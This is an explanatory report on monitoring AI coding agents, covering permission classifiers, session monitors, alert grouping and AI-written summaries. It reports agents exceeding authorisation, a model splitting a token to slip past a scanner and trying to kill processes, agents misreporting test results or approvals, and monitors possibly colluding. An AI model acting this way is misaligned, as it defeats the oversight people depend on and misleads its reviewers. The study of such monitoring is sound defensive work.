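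By August 2026 Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic, because these attacks were more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted. In another Anthropic trial, the classifier caught far more planted commands than human testers did.

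### A stress test on ambiguous tasks

An independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks involved cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

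Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Agents made 36.8% of the changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. This happened most often when the usual command-line tool was unavailable and the agent instead edited a file that recorded the system's state. The following breakdown combines totals from Machine Heart with percentages from Ji and colleagues.

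| Outcome | Classifier checked the action | File edit without a check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |

Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier blocked only 29.7% of the unauthorised ones. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its blocks were almost unrelated to whether the user had given permission. Its precision was still 55%, far above the 0.9% at the hypothetical company, because 56% of the actions in the test were unauthorised. Precision measured on a test with many violations is therefore a poor guide to performance where violations are rare.

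Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Someone had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions as wrong. The stress test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had permitted. Anthropic had found that most of its own misses occurred at this step. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

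Machine Heart reports two patterns that fit this explanation. The miss rate was 94.4% for actions aimed at a single object and 77.6% for those with the widest reach. The classifier also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-risk environments and 9.2% in low-risk ones. It seems to have responded partly to how dangerous an action looked. The correct answers are open to some doubt, because another Claude model made the initial judgements, though people checked them. Reasonable people can also disagree about what a vague request permits.

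Neither 17% nor 81% is the miss rate in ordinary use. An organisation whose users give vague instructions has more reason to worry about the higher figure. The unchecked file edits are easier to assess because they result from the design, not the testers' choice of tasks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), in a comparison of approval systems, describes a later version of Claude Code in which file operations already allowed inside the working folder still skip the classifier.

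### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI checked whole sessions after they ended. According to Tarre, the programme OpenAI described in March 2026 used GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine internal coding sessions. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this monitor received everything, including the agent's reasoning text, messages and tool results. It assigned each suspicious session a category and a severity level, and people reviewed the serious ones. The monitor covered 99.9% of traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups.

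In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which OpenAI staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming.

These counts do limit how common false alarms could have been. If there were at least 20 million sessions, at most one in 20,000 raised a moderate-severity alert. At that rate, the hypothetical company would see only one false alarm every two days, even if every alert was false.

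But the counts reveal very little about recall. With 1,000 alerts, the monitor could have caught every real violation of moderate severity if the 20 million sessions contained 200 of them, but it must have missed at least half if they contained 2,000. Similarly, the absence of top-level alerts could mean that serious scheming did not occur or that the monitor failed to recognise it. The deliberate tests could help settle this, but only with a count of how many the staff ran and how many raised no alert.

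OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees only report what they notice, and the problems that are obvious to a person may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real monitoring in several respects. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses problems in real traffic, which sampling can partly address.

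Alert counts are hard to compare over time for the same reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour is the most obvious explanation, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest it, but OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning text had become less useful for monitoring, which could reduce the number of flags even if behaviour stayed the same.

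### What a score leaves out

A score of 0.8 might mean that an agent used someone else's password, or that it deleted a folder with an alarming name. A reviewer who receives only the score has to investigate from the beginning, and software that sorts alerts by score will treat the two cases as equally urgent. OpenAI's categories and severity levels preserve some of the information that a single score leaves out. Auto mode also produces a reason for each denial, but sends it to the agent.

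The score also reflects only the context the monitor received. Uploading source code may be routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a serious leak if the destination is public. Until Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier information about which it was, the two uploads could look identical. But extra context does not always help, as Anthropic found when it added tool results and the agent's messages.

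Harms that nobody anticipated are harder to score. Axelsson distinguished between signature detection, which looks for known kinds of bad behaviour, and anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Anomaly detection might catch harms that the designers of signatures did not think of, but an attacker can gradually train it to treat bad behaviour as normal. It is also prone to false alarms when it monitors AI agents, because people keep giving them new tasks and unusual actions are therefore common. Since real harm is rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can mean that most alerts are false.

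A language model that applies written rules falls between the two. Auto mode's classifier has more than 20 rules about what to block, but it is instructed to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording, so it may recognise a new way of deleting someone's data. A harm that no rule covers is much less likely to receive a high score. This weakens Srikumar and Nguyen's case for monitoring as a defence against failures that designers did not foresee.

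### Shared blind spots

When the monitor is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, the two may make the same mistakes. An agent might delete a test server because it wrongly assumes that no other team uses it, and a monitor with the same training might make the same assumption. More worryingly, a model with goals of its own might recognise another copy's misconduct and choose not to report it. OpenAI said in March that it had seen no evidence of agents pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but that finding is based partly on monitors of this kind.

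OpenAI responds to this concern by saying that several different monitors, including older models, check every session. It still relies mainly on its most capable models, partly because the misbehaviour it usually sees is that the models being monitored are too determined to finish the task. Critics point out that models from one company may still share faults, especially if engineers trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

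How much an additional monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same violations. If two monitors each miss a share m and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If m is 10%, two independent monitors would together miss 1% of violations. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 5.5%, and if they always missed the same violations, the second monitor would add nothing. Flagging every session that either monitor flags would also increase false alarms, at most doubling them if both have the same false positive rate.

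Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information. The scores of two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely than those of a classifier and a probe. Combining a classifier with a probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. A second monitor that works in a different way may therefore be more valuable than another language model.

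Monitors can also differ in what they read. Anthropic argues that a classifier that ignores reasoning can catch a model that hides its intentions but takes a forbidden action. A monitor with access to the reasoning can catch a harmful-looking plan even when the model's actions look harmless. At the hypothetical company, a check on tool calls and a check on reasoning text would be less likely to fail together than two copies of either, though both could still miss a sincere mistake about who owns a server.

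## Grouping alerts into cases

A monitor that scores single actions could leave the hypothetical company with about 8,000 alerts a day, while its reviewers can open only 400 items. Grouping software narrows that gap by combining related alerts into cases, so a reviewer opens one item instead of dozens. Computer security researchers call this alert correlation and began working on it around 2000, when intrusion detection systems were already producing more alarms than people could investigate. *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms* (Julisch, 2003) reports thousands of alarms a day, up to 99% of them false.

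### Removing duplicates

*A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) describes a system with ten components and reports separate tests of most of them. The software first converts all alerts to a common format, so that different detectors' names for the same event match. It then compares each new alert with those from the previous two seconds. It merges two alerts if they come from different detectors and agree in every field they share except their times.

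At the hypothetical company, a check on tool calls and a check on reasoning text might both flag the same login. Merging the two alerts loses almost no information if the merged alert records that both monitors flagged it, because agreement between monitors that work differently is itself evidence. Merging reduces alert volume more when the detectors overlap more. Volume fell by 28% on data from a hacking competition where two detectors covered most of the traffic, and by much less on other data.

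A looser rule merges all alerts that have the same source and target and occur within two minutes of each other. In a classroom hacking exercise with a lot of password guessing, it cut the number of alerts by 99%. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked command would likewise produce one case instead of fifty alerts.

Valeur and colleagues also checked whether each attack could have worked. Attacks on two decoy machines set off about 260,000 alerts in ten days, and the software marked 97% of them as failed attacks, mostly because the target lacked the weakness being attacked. Giving failed attacks less weight makes sense when the attackers are strangers on the internet. It is riskier with a company's own agents, because a failed attempt shows what an agent will try, and the company will still be using the same model afterward.

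### Clustering by similarity

Related alerts often differ slightly, so exact matching misses them. In 2001 Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, proposed comparing each new alert Y with every existing case X, feature by feature:

SIM(X, Y) = Σ Eⱼ · SIM(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) / Σ Eⱼ.

SIM(Xⱼ, Yⱼ) measures how well feature j matches, from 0 to 1. Eⱼ, also from 0 to 1, is how strongly we would expect that feature to match if the alerts were related. The new alert joins the most similar case if their overall similarity is above a threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new case.

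Suppose two alerts at the company involve the same kind of action and the same account. Both features match perfectly and have an expectation of 1. The alerts concern different databases (similarity 0, expectation 0.5) and occurred several hours apart (similarity 0.5, expectation 0.5). The overall similarity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.75, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would merge them. That would be a mistake if one database holds test data and the other holds customer records. Engineers can prevent it by setting a minimum similarity for the target database, which blocks the merger however well the other features match.

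In three weeks of live traffic, this method turned 4,439 alerts into 604 cases, although the paper's summary gives a reduction of only one-half to two-thirds. One case combined ten small probes, sent from two similar addresses over nearly six days, that would each have been easy to dismiss alone.

### Finding the root cause

Julisch looked for what caused alarms. At one site, employees set them off by shopping on Amazon, because its web addresses contained the text "/exec/", which the detector associated with a weakness in a Cisco network switch. Such causes keep producing alarms until someone deals with them.

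His software replaced specific values with broader ones, such as "web server" for a machine's address or "workday" for a date, until a large group of alarms fitted one description. A person then worked out the cause and fixed it or wrote a rule to filter out its alarms. In 192 monthly logs from 16 detection systems, an average of 18 descriptions per log covered 90% of the alarms, and interpreting them took one to two hours. If the same proportion held at the company, a few descriptions would account for 7,200 of its 8,000 daily alerts, but the remaining 800 would still be twice what the reviewers can open.

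On four of the systems, Julisch tested one month's filter rules on the next month's alarms. The rules removed 70% of alarms on average, but the share ranged from almost nothing to well over 90%. In one month they removed only 18%, because a temporary network fault had set off more than 560,000 alarms that no earlier rule covered. Julisch was working with old logs and could not fix the underlying problems, so he wrote rules for malicious causes as well as harmless ones. The 70% therefore measures how repetitive the alarms were, not how many a team could safely ignore.

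### Linking by cause or sequence

Ning and colleagues, whose work Valeur and colleagues discuss, linked alerts by cause. An expert lists the prerequisites and consequences of each type of alert, and the software connects two alerts if a consequence of the earlier one supplies a prerequisite of the later one. At the company, one consequence of reading a credentials file would be that the agent holds a password. Logging in to the payroll server requires a password, so the software would link the two alerts and show them in order, giving a reviewer more information than either alert alone.

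Valeur and colleagues instead looked for fixed patterns, such as a scan followed by a break-in and then a gain in privileges. This barely reduced the number of alerts but made the cases more informative. The method depended heavily on complete data. In logs from a US Air Force network that probably contained many such attacks, the software found none, because the scan alerts lacked the addresses of the machines scanned. The pattern also had a 20-minute time limit, so an attacker who took longer could escape detection.

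Methods based on prerequisites and consequences have a more serious weakness. Many of them assume that a real attack sets off several alerts, so they discard any alert they cannot link to another. Valeur and colleagues found no experimental support for this assumption. An agent that does serious damage with a single command would produce an isolated alert, which these systems would discard.

### Ranking by severity

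Reviewers who cannot open every case must prioritise. In *A Mission-Impact-Based Approach to INFOSEC Alarm Correlation*, Porras, Fong and Valdes ranked security alerts by their likely effect on the organisation's work. In Valeur and colleagues' version, an administrator gives each system separate values for secrecy, integrity and availability. A public website might get a low secrecy value, since anyone can read it, but a high integrity value. The priority of an attack that alters data then depends on its target's integrity value.

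Ranking keeps every case, but if the company has 800 cases and time to review 400, nobody will review the lower half. The values also reflect one administrator's judgement at one time. A test server may have a low value even though it stores a password for the customer database, so an agent's intrusion there would rank near the bottom.

### Volume reduced and true alerts lost

Security researchers measured how much grouping reduced the volume of alerts much more carefully than they measured what was lost. Valeur and colleagues explain that none of their datasets had a detailed enough record of the attacks to test each component, so they checked the output by hand.

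Language models can now do some of this sorting. The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode, which rechecks flagged actions, is a useful comparison because Anthropic measured both false positives and false negatives.

| Method | Reduction in volume | True alerts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates (Valeur and colleagues) | 28% at best | Not measured |
| Merging by source and target (Valeur and colleagues) | 99% at best | Not measured |
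| Clustering by similarity, live traffic (Valdes and Skinner) | 4,439 alerts to 604 cases | Not measured |
| Clustering by similarity, simulated attack (Valdes and Skinner) | More than 1,000 alerts to about 60 | Not measured |
| Filtering by root cause (Julisch) | 70% on average | Not measured |
| Second look by a language model (Anthropic) | About 95% of harmless flagged actions cleared | About 11% of overeager flagged actions |

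The 11% is based on only about five actions, but it can help estimate whether the second look is worthwhile. If the company applied it to the 101 sessions a day flagged by a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about six would remain, and reviewers would save some 19 hours a day. The company would also miss about 36 more real violations a year. Since reading all 101 sessions takes only a quarter of the team's time, the company would do better to skip the second look.

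### Alarm floods

Control rooms in refineries and power stations have had the same problem for decades, and their engineers have set numerical limits. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, similarly treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. Under that standard, an alarm flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

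Each reviewer at the company opens one session every 12 minutes, which is close to the acceptable alarm rate for a plant operator. Dividing 8,000 alerts among the ten reviewers would give each about 17 every ten minutes, a flood that would last all day. The comparison is rough because a plant operator must act on an alarm while running the plant, whereas a reviewer mainly has to read.

The best-known alarm flood occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Investigators found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*: there were too many alarms for the operators to respond as effectively, and the control screens did not give them the overview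 of the process they needed.

Better grouping would have solved only part of the problem, because the control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, and a well-grouped case would have contained the same error.

Alarm floods tend to come when people most need to think clearly, because one fault can trigger many alarms. If a shared login service failed, hundreds of AI agents could try unusual workarounds within minutes. A daily average would hide this, so the company should also track the number of alerts in its busiest ten minutes. Grouping alerts by root cause would help, provided that the software did not put alerts about an agent using the outage to do something worse in the same case.

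### Adding up weak evidence

Grouping can also reveal violations that no single alert would. Suppose an agent opens a file outside its project, and this is twice as likely in a session with a violation as in a harmless one. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, here 2. One such sign is worth very little. But if a session contains ten independent signs of this strength, and nothing that points the other way, their ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At the company, the odds of a violation start at 1 to 9,999, so they become

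1,024 / 9,999 ≈ 0.102,

which is a probability of about 9%. A reviewer would find one real violation in about every eleven such sessions, compared with one in more than a hundred alerts from the monitor with a 1% false positive rate.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, so software can keep a running total as the agent works. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, does this:

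S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log[P(xₜ | violation) / P(xₜ | harmless)]).

Here xₜ is what the monitor observes at action t, and S starts at zero. The software raises an alert when S passes a set threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays the detection of violations.

Suppose a sign appears in 20% of actions during a violation and in 10% otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, each sign adds 1 to the total. An action without a sign subtracts about 0.17, because it is weak evidence against a violation. Ten signs in a row would bring the total to 10, but with five ordinary actions between consecutive signs, the total would be only about 2.4.

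Taking the maximum with zero keeps an agent's earlier ordinary actions from offsetting later signs of misbehaviour, because the total restarts from zero whenever the evidence favours innocence. Without this reset, 150 ordinary actions would take the total to about −25, and an agent that then began to misbehave would have to show 26 signs before the total rose above zero. The reset suits violations that begin partway through a session, as when an agent meets an obstacle and starts looking for a way around it.

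The calculation greatly overstates the probability of a violation if the signs are correlated. If one oddly named folder sets off ten different rules, the ten signs count as only one, and the probability is 0.02% instead of 9%. Partial correlation also lowers the probability sharply. If each sign after the first is only 1.2 times as likely in a violation as in a harmless session, given the signs before it, the combined ratio is about 10 and the probability is about 0.1%. Software that treated these signs as independent would flag many harmless sessions with high confidence.

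The correct ratio for each new sign accounts for the earlier signs, but estimating it requires many examples of violations, which few organisations have. Removing duplicates before adding up the evidence is cruder but much easier.

### Judging whole sessions

Counting signs of trouble works only if each action shows one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) argues that a monitor must also check what a sequence of actions is working toward. It describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never saw the complete token.

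OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops and can pause it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and those they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so it is hard to say how much the monitor improved detection.

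The low-severity label also deserves some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out and had no effect. A severity scale based on results would put this near the bottom, while one based on what the model attempted would put it much higher.

The token example was also fairly easy for a monitor with access to the reasoning, because the model wrote there that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor would have more trouble with a model that didn't write down its purpose. Even so, the argument for looking at sequences is convincing, and it also applies across sessions. One or more agents could spread a violation over many short sessions, much as the attacker that Valdes and Skinner detected spread probes over nearly six days. The company would then have to group sessions by account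 or target to see the pattern.

### What a case hides

Grouping alerts into a case always leaves some information out of the reviewer's first view, and the order of events is easily lost. For example, a case that lists one permission request and one folder deletion doesn't show whether the agent asked before deleting the folder, as it should have, or only afterward.

Merging alerts also loses information about timing. When Valeur and colleagues' software merges alerts with the same source and target, it keeps only the earliest start time and the latest end time. Sixty alerts at regular intervals through the day might come from a scheduled job, while one at the start of the day and 59 in the last minute would suggest something urgent, but both cases would have the same start and end times.

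The software also blanks most fields where the merged alerts differ. Valdes and Skinner's method is better because it keeps the different values as lists, but it still loses the connections between them. If a case lists two accounts and two databases, a reviewer cannot tell which account opened which database.

The most dangerous risk of grouping alerts is that a reviewer will miss the one that differs from the rest. Suppose a case contains 60 similar alerts, only one of which points to a real problem, and a reviewer opens three at random. The reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing the real one. Opening 30 would raise the chance to 50% but use up much of the time that grouping had saved. If the reviewer sees three harmless alerts and closes the case, the other 57 close unread, and the company's records will list all 60 as reviewed by a person.

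Both systems keep links from each case to its original alerts, so a reviewer with enough time can recover the details. Software could make this more practical by picking out the alerts that differ most from the rest of the case. If 59 alerts concern a test server and one concerns payroll, the reviewer should see the payroll alert first. This works only if the important difference is in a field that the software compares.

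### Rules that outlive their reason

Once a team understands a group of false alarms, it usually writes a rule to suppress them. Suppose a company approves a data migration in March and adds a rule that discards alerts about the migration account's logins to the customer database. The migration ends in April, but nobody removes the rule. When an agent finds the account's password in June and uses it without permission, the monitor flags the login and the rule discards the alert. The failure is hard to notice because the rule's only visible effect is fewer alerts in the queue.

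Julisch argued that filtering is reasonably safe if the person writing the rules is skilled, attackers do not know the rules, and the environment does not change in ways the writer did not anticipate. He did not measure the risk and doubted there was a simple way to do so. Companies that run AI agents will struggle to meet the last condition because they often change their models, tools and permissions.

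He recommended making rules as specific as possible and removing those that no longer match many alarms, because an obsolete rule saves little work but can still hide a real attack. The company's rule could have named the migration's session identifiers instead of the whole account. He also advised keeping the rules secret. For AI agents, this means keeping the monitor's configuration out of any folder they can read, since OpenAI's model easily adapted to a scanner once it had information on what the scanner blocked. Finally, he suggested filtering mainly alerts about attacks that cannot harm their target, which limits the damage if a rule is wrong.

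An expiry date would have prevented the June failure more simply. If each rule lapses after 30 days unless a named person renews it, forgetting a rule brings the alerts back instead of hiding them. The company should also keep the alerts that its rules suppress, so that reviewers can check some of them, and plant test cases that match the rules to see what gets through. Fixing the cause is better still. If the company had cancelled the migration account's password in April, the agent could not have used it in June, and the rule would have been unnecessary.

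## Summaries written by AI for human readers

A reviewer who opens a case at the hypothetical company may face 60 alerts from several sessions of 200 actions each, far more than anyone can read in 12 minutes. The company could have a language model summarize each session first. A person can read a 300-word summary in just over a minute, so ten reviewers could read about 4,000 summaries a day instead of reviewing 400 sessions. But for most sessions, they would know only what the model wrote.

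### Hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic developed a method of this kind to monitor computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the method works.

In the first stage, a language model summarises each interaction, which is one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary contains a few hundred. The summary has a set structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.

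The summaries are short enough that hundreds fit into a single model's input. In the second stage, a model reads them together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down the kinds of activity, analyses potential harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns the usage to one of several tiers of harm, which its instructions define with examples. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which reports people should read.

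A reviewer starts with the AI-written summary. If it describes a possible violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions to check the summary's claims, and a random sample of the others to see whether the cited ones were typical.

### Harm that no single interaction shows

A click farm defrauds advertisers by clicking on their online adverts. One request to click a button could just as easily come from someone testing a website, so a classifier would reasonably give it a low score. Three hundred low scores still look harmless when software adds them up. The methods for accumulating weak evidence described in the previous section would not help either, because they need each action to be at least slightly suspicious. A summary can include what the user clicked on, which a score leaves out, so a summary that lists 300 clicks on adverts and no website under test makes the purpose fairly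 obvious.

The method can also reveal harms that nobody specified. Anthropic tells the model to flag overtly harmful activity even if it is not on the written list of harms. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly mention. This supports Srikumar and Nguyen's argument that monitoring can catch unforeseen failures. But almost anyone would recognise this example as dangerous, whereas an agent that logs in with a colleague's password leaves a much more ordinary record. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had found in real use was a small amount of advertising spam, so the system had handled few serious cases.

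A report on one user cannot reveal a fraud spread over 300 accounts. Anthropic's separate Clio system analyzes conversations from many users together. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* that a model first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups conversations with similar attributes into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster from a sample of its conversations. The software then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. OpenAI similarly uses AI judges to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether the model had misbehaved, and cluster the results.

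Clio is cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and good at identifying common topics. On 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. But to protect privacy, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. The hypothetical company has about 30 violations a month. If they all formed one cluster, Clio would discard it under that minimum, and if they were scattered among larger clusters, the summaries would probably not mention them. Clio can show an organisation what its systems are mostly doing, but finding rare violations requires a method that examines individual users or sessions.

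### The validation and its limits

Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from real use and from internal attempts to provoke misuse. Raters answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete (included everything important). Anthropic counted "Yes" and "Mostly" as sufficient for judging harm. By that standard, 96% of summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough. The model is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

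The evidence for usage reports is weaker. They contain broader inferences, which are harder to check, and Sumers and colleagues say only that reviewers found them highly reliable in practice. The team measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements but published no figures. The reviewers had read each report before judging the user, which may have swayed them, since people tend to rely too much on machine judgements. If a report made a user's activity look harmless, its reader had no reason to open the interactions and discover what was missing.

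Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. If 2% of interaction summaries are incomplete, a report based on 300 of them will include about six incomplete ones. The chance that all 300 are complete is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If 4% are inaccurate, about 12 will contain misleading content, and some of these may also be incomplete.

If one summary omits signs of a click farm, it hardly matters, because the other summaries show the same pattern. But a single serious act can appear in only one of the 300 summaries, and if that summary leaves it out, the usage report will too. Hierarchical summarisation is therefore better suited to detecting repeated misuse than to detecting an agent that does one dangerous thing in an otherwise ordinary session.

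The average also doesn't show which summaries are defective. At 2%, the hypothetical company would have 200 incomplete summaries a day. If the defects were random, they would affect the summary of a real violation about seven times a year. But if the model left out every violation, that would account for only one of the 200 each day, and 98% of summaries would still be complete. Raters who checked 1,000 random summaries would probably see no violation. Anthropic's deliberate misuse tests should have made harmful cases more common in its sample, but its published percentages combine those tests with ordinary use.

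### Omission and distortion in agents' reports

Researchers have much more data on another kind of summary, the report that a coding agent writes about its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,115 real sessions that had both a report and a log. The typical session had 59 actions and a report that made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. That low share is not alarming in itself, because readers don't need a report to mention every file the agent opened.

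The distortions are more worrying. Agents' reports matched what they had done when they followed their plans, but the further they departed from those plans, the more their reports resembled the plans rather than the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak warning sign.

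*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether the information missing from coding agents' reports matters. A model wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained. The same model answered 92.7% of them correctly with the full record and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. The difference was still about 36 points on a sample of questions that both this model and a second one judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

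In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error when certain users next connected from another device, but its progress reports did not explain this. More often, a report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed over half of the loss to this lack of detail. Adding only a mention of a missing fact did not help, but adding the evidence behind it raised scores by about 19 points.

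Reports also contain false statements. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In a separate set of claims that agents later admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. It had really taken those steps, but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the task was unfinished.

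A false statement about permission could mislead a safety reviewer even more. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined notes that agents write for themselves when they run out of space for their history. In tests of two small models, 0.1% of one model's notes and 1.3% of the other's claimed an approval that did not exist. In one case, someone had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the note mentioned only the approval. If the agent then renamed the folder, a reviewer who relied on that note would mistake the violation for a permitted action.

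### How far these results transfer

An agent's report on its own work differs from a summary that a separate model writes for a safety reviewer. Agents may have learned in training to present their work as successful, while Anthropic's summariser has explicit instructions to look for harm. Most of the studies also concern ordinary programming, where a missing detail may be inconvenient but not dangerous.

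The closest comparison is another experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which a model rewrote the agents' reports using the full record, at about the same total length. The share of questions that a reader could answer rose from 67% to 75%, which still left a quarter unanswered. So who writes the summary and what they can read both matter. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 98% because Anthropic's raters asked whether a summary contained enough to judge harm, whereas Xu and colleagues asked about many details of the work. A summary written to answer one question can be a poor source for another, which is a problem when reviewers are looking for a harm that the summariser's instructions did not anticipate.

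A separate summariser may also repeat the agent's mistakes, because the record normally includes the agent's claims about its work and a model may accept them too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check claims against session logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, but a person found support for only 36%. Text in the monitored record can also influence the summariser, which is why Anthropic keeps its exact prompt secret.

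The most important figure here is how often a real violation is still recognisable in the summary of a long agent session, and nobody has published it yet. Existing studies suggest that an organisation should not assume the rate is close to 98%.

### Links back to the raw record

The most useful safeguard is to link each claim in a summary to the log entries that support it. Models can already produce such links reliably. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of business systems with several agents, 99 of 100 AI-written audit reports had working citations and exact quotations.

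Links to the original record can also help automated monitors. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used software to group related parts of an agent's record while keeping the location of each original entry. In most tests, eight models were better at finding important decisions and the evidence for them with this grouped version than with direct access to the record. Even so, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure in real sessions where a user had later objected to the agent's work.

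Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking every claimed outcome to the action that verified it. A claim that all tests passed would then stand out if no test run was attached. Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the log, and it found 87% of the false or unsupported ones. The same underlying model found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for such claims. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a similar check that removes unsupported entries from agents' notes.

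None of these checks can reveal what a summary left out, because an omitted fact has no link. Following links also takes time: if the company's reviewers spent three minutes on the links in each summary, the team could handle about 1,100 summaries a day instead of 4,000. The company would also have to keep the original telemetry for as long as anyone might need to follow the links.

### Fixed fields

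Another safeguard is to require every summary to answer the same questions. At the company, these might include which credentials the agent used, who approved what, which commands the system blocked, and what the agent deleted. A reviewer can see that something is missing if a field is blank, whereas a free-form summary may not mention the subject at all. Software can fill some fields directly from the log, which avoids the model's errors in those fields.

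*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, finds that the more reliable systems organise the log before a model writes about it, and produce less natural prose in exchange for accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured the benefit by adding different summaries to the agents' existing reports. The table shows results on questions whose answers a reader could not easily infer.

| Summary added to the reports | Typical added length in characters | Questions answered |
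|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7% |
| Free-form | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Structured | 3,184 | 28.1% |
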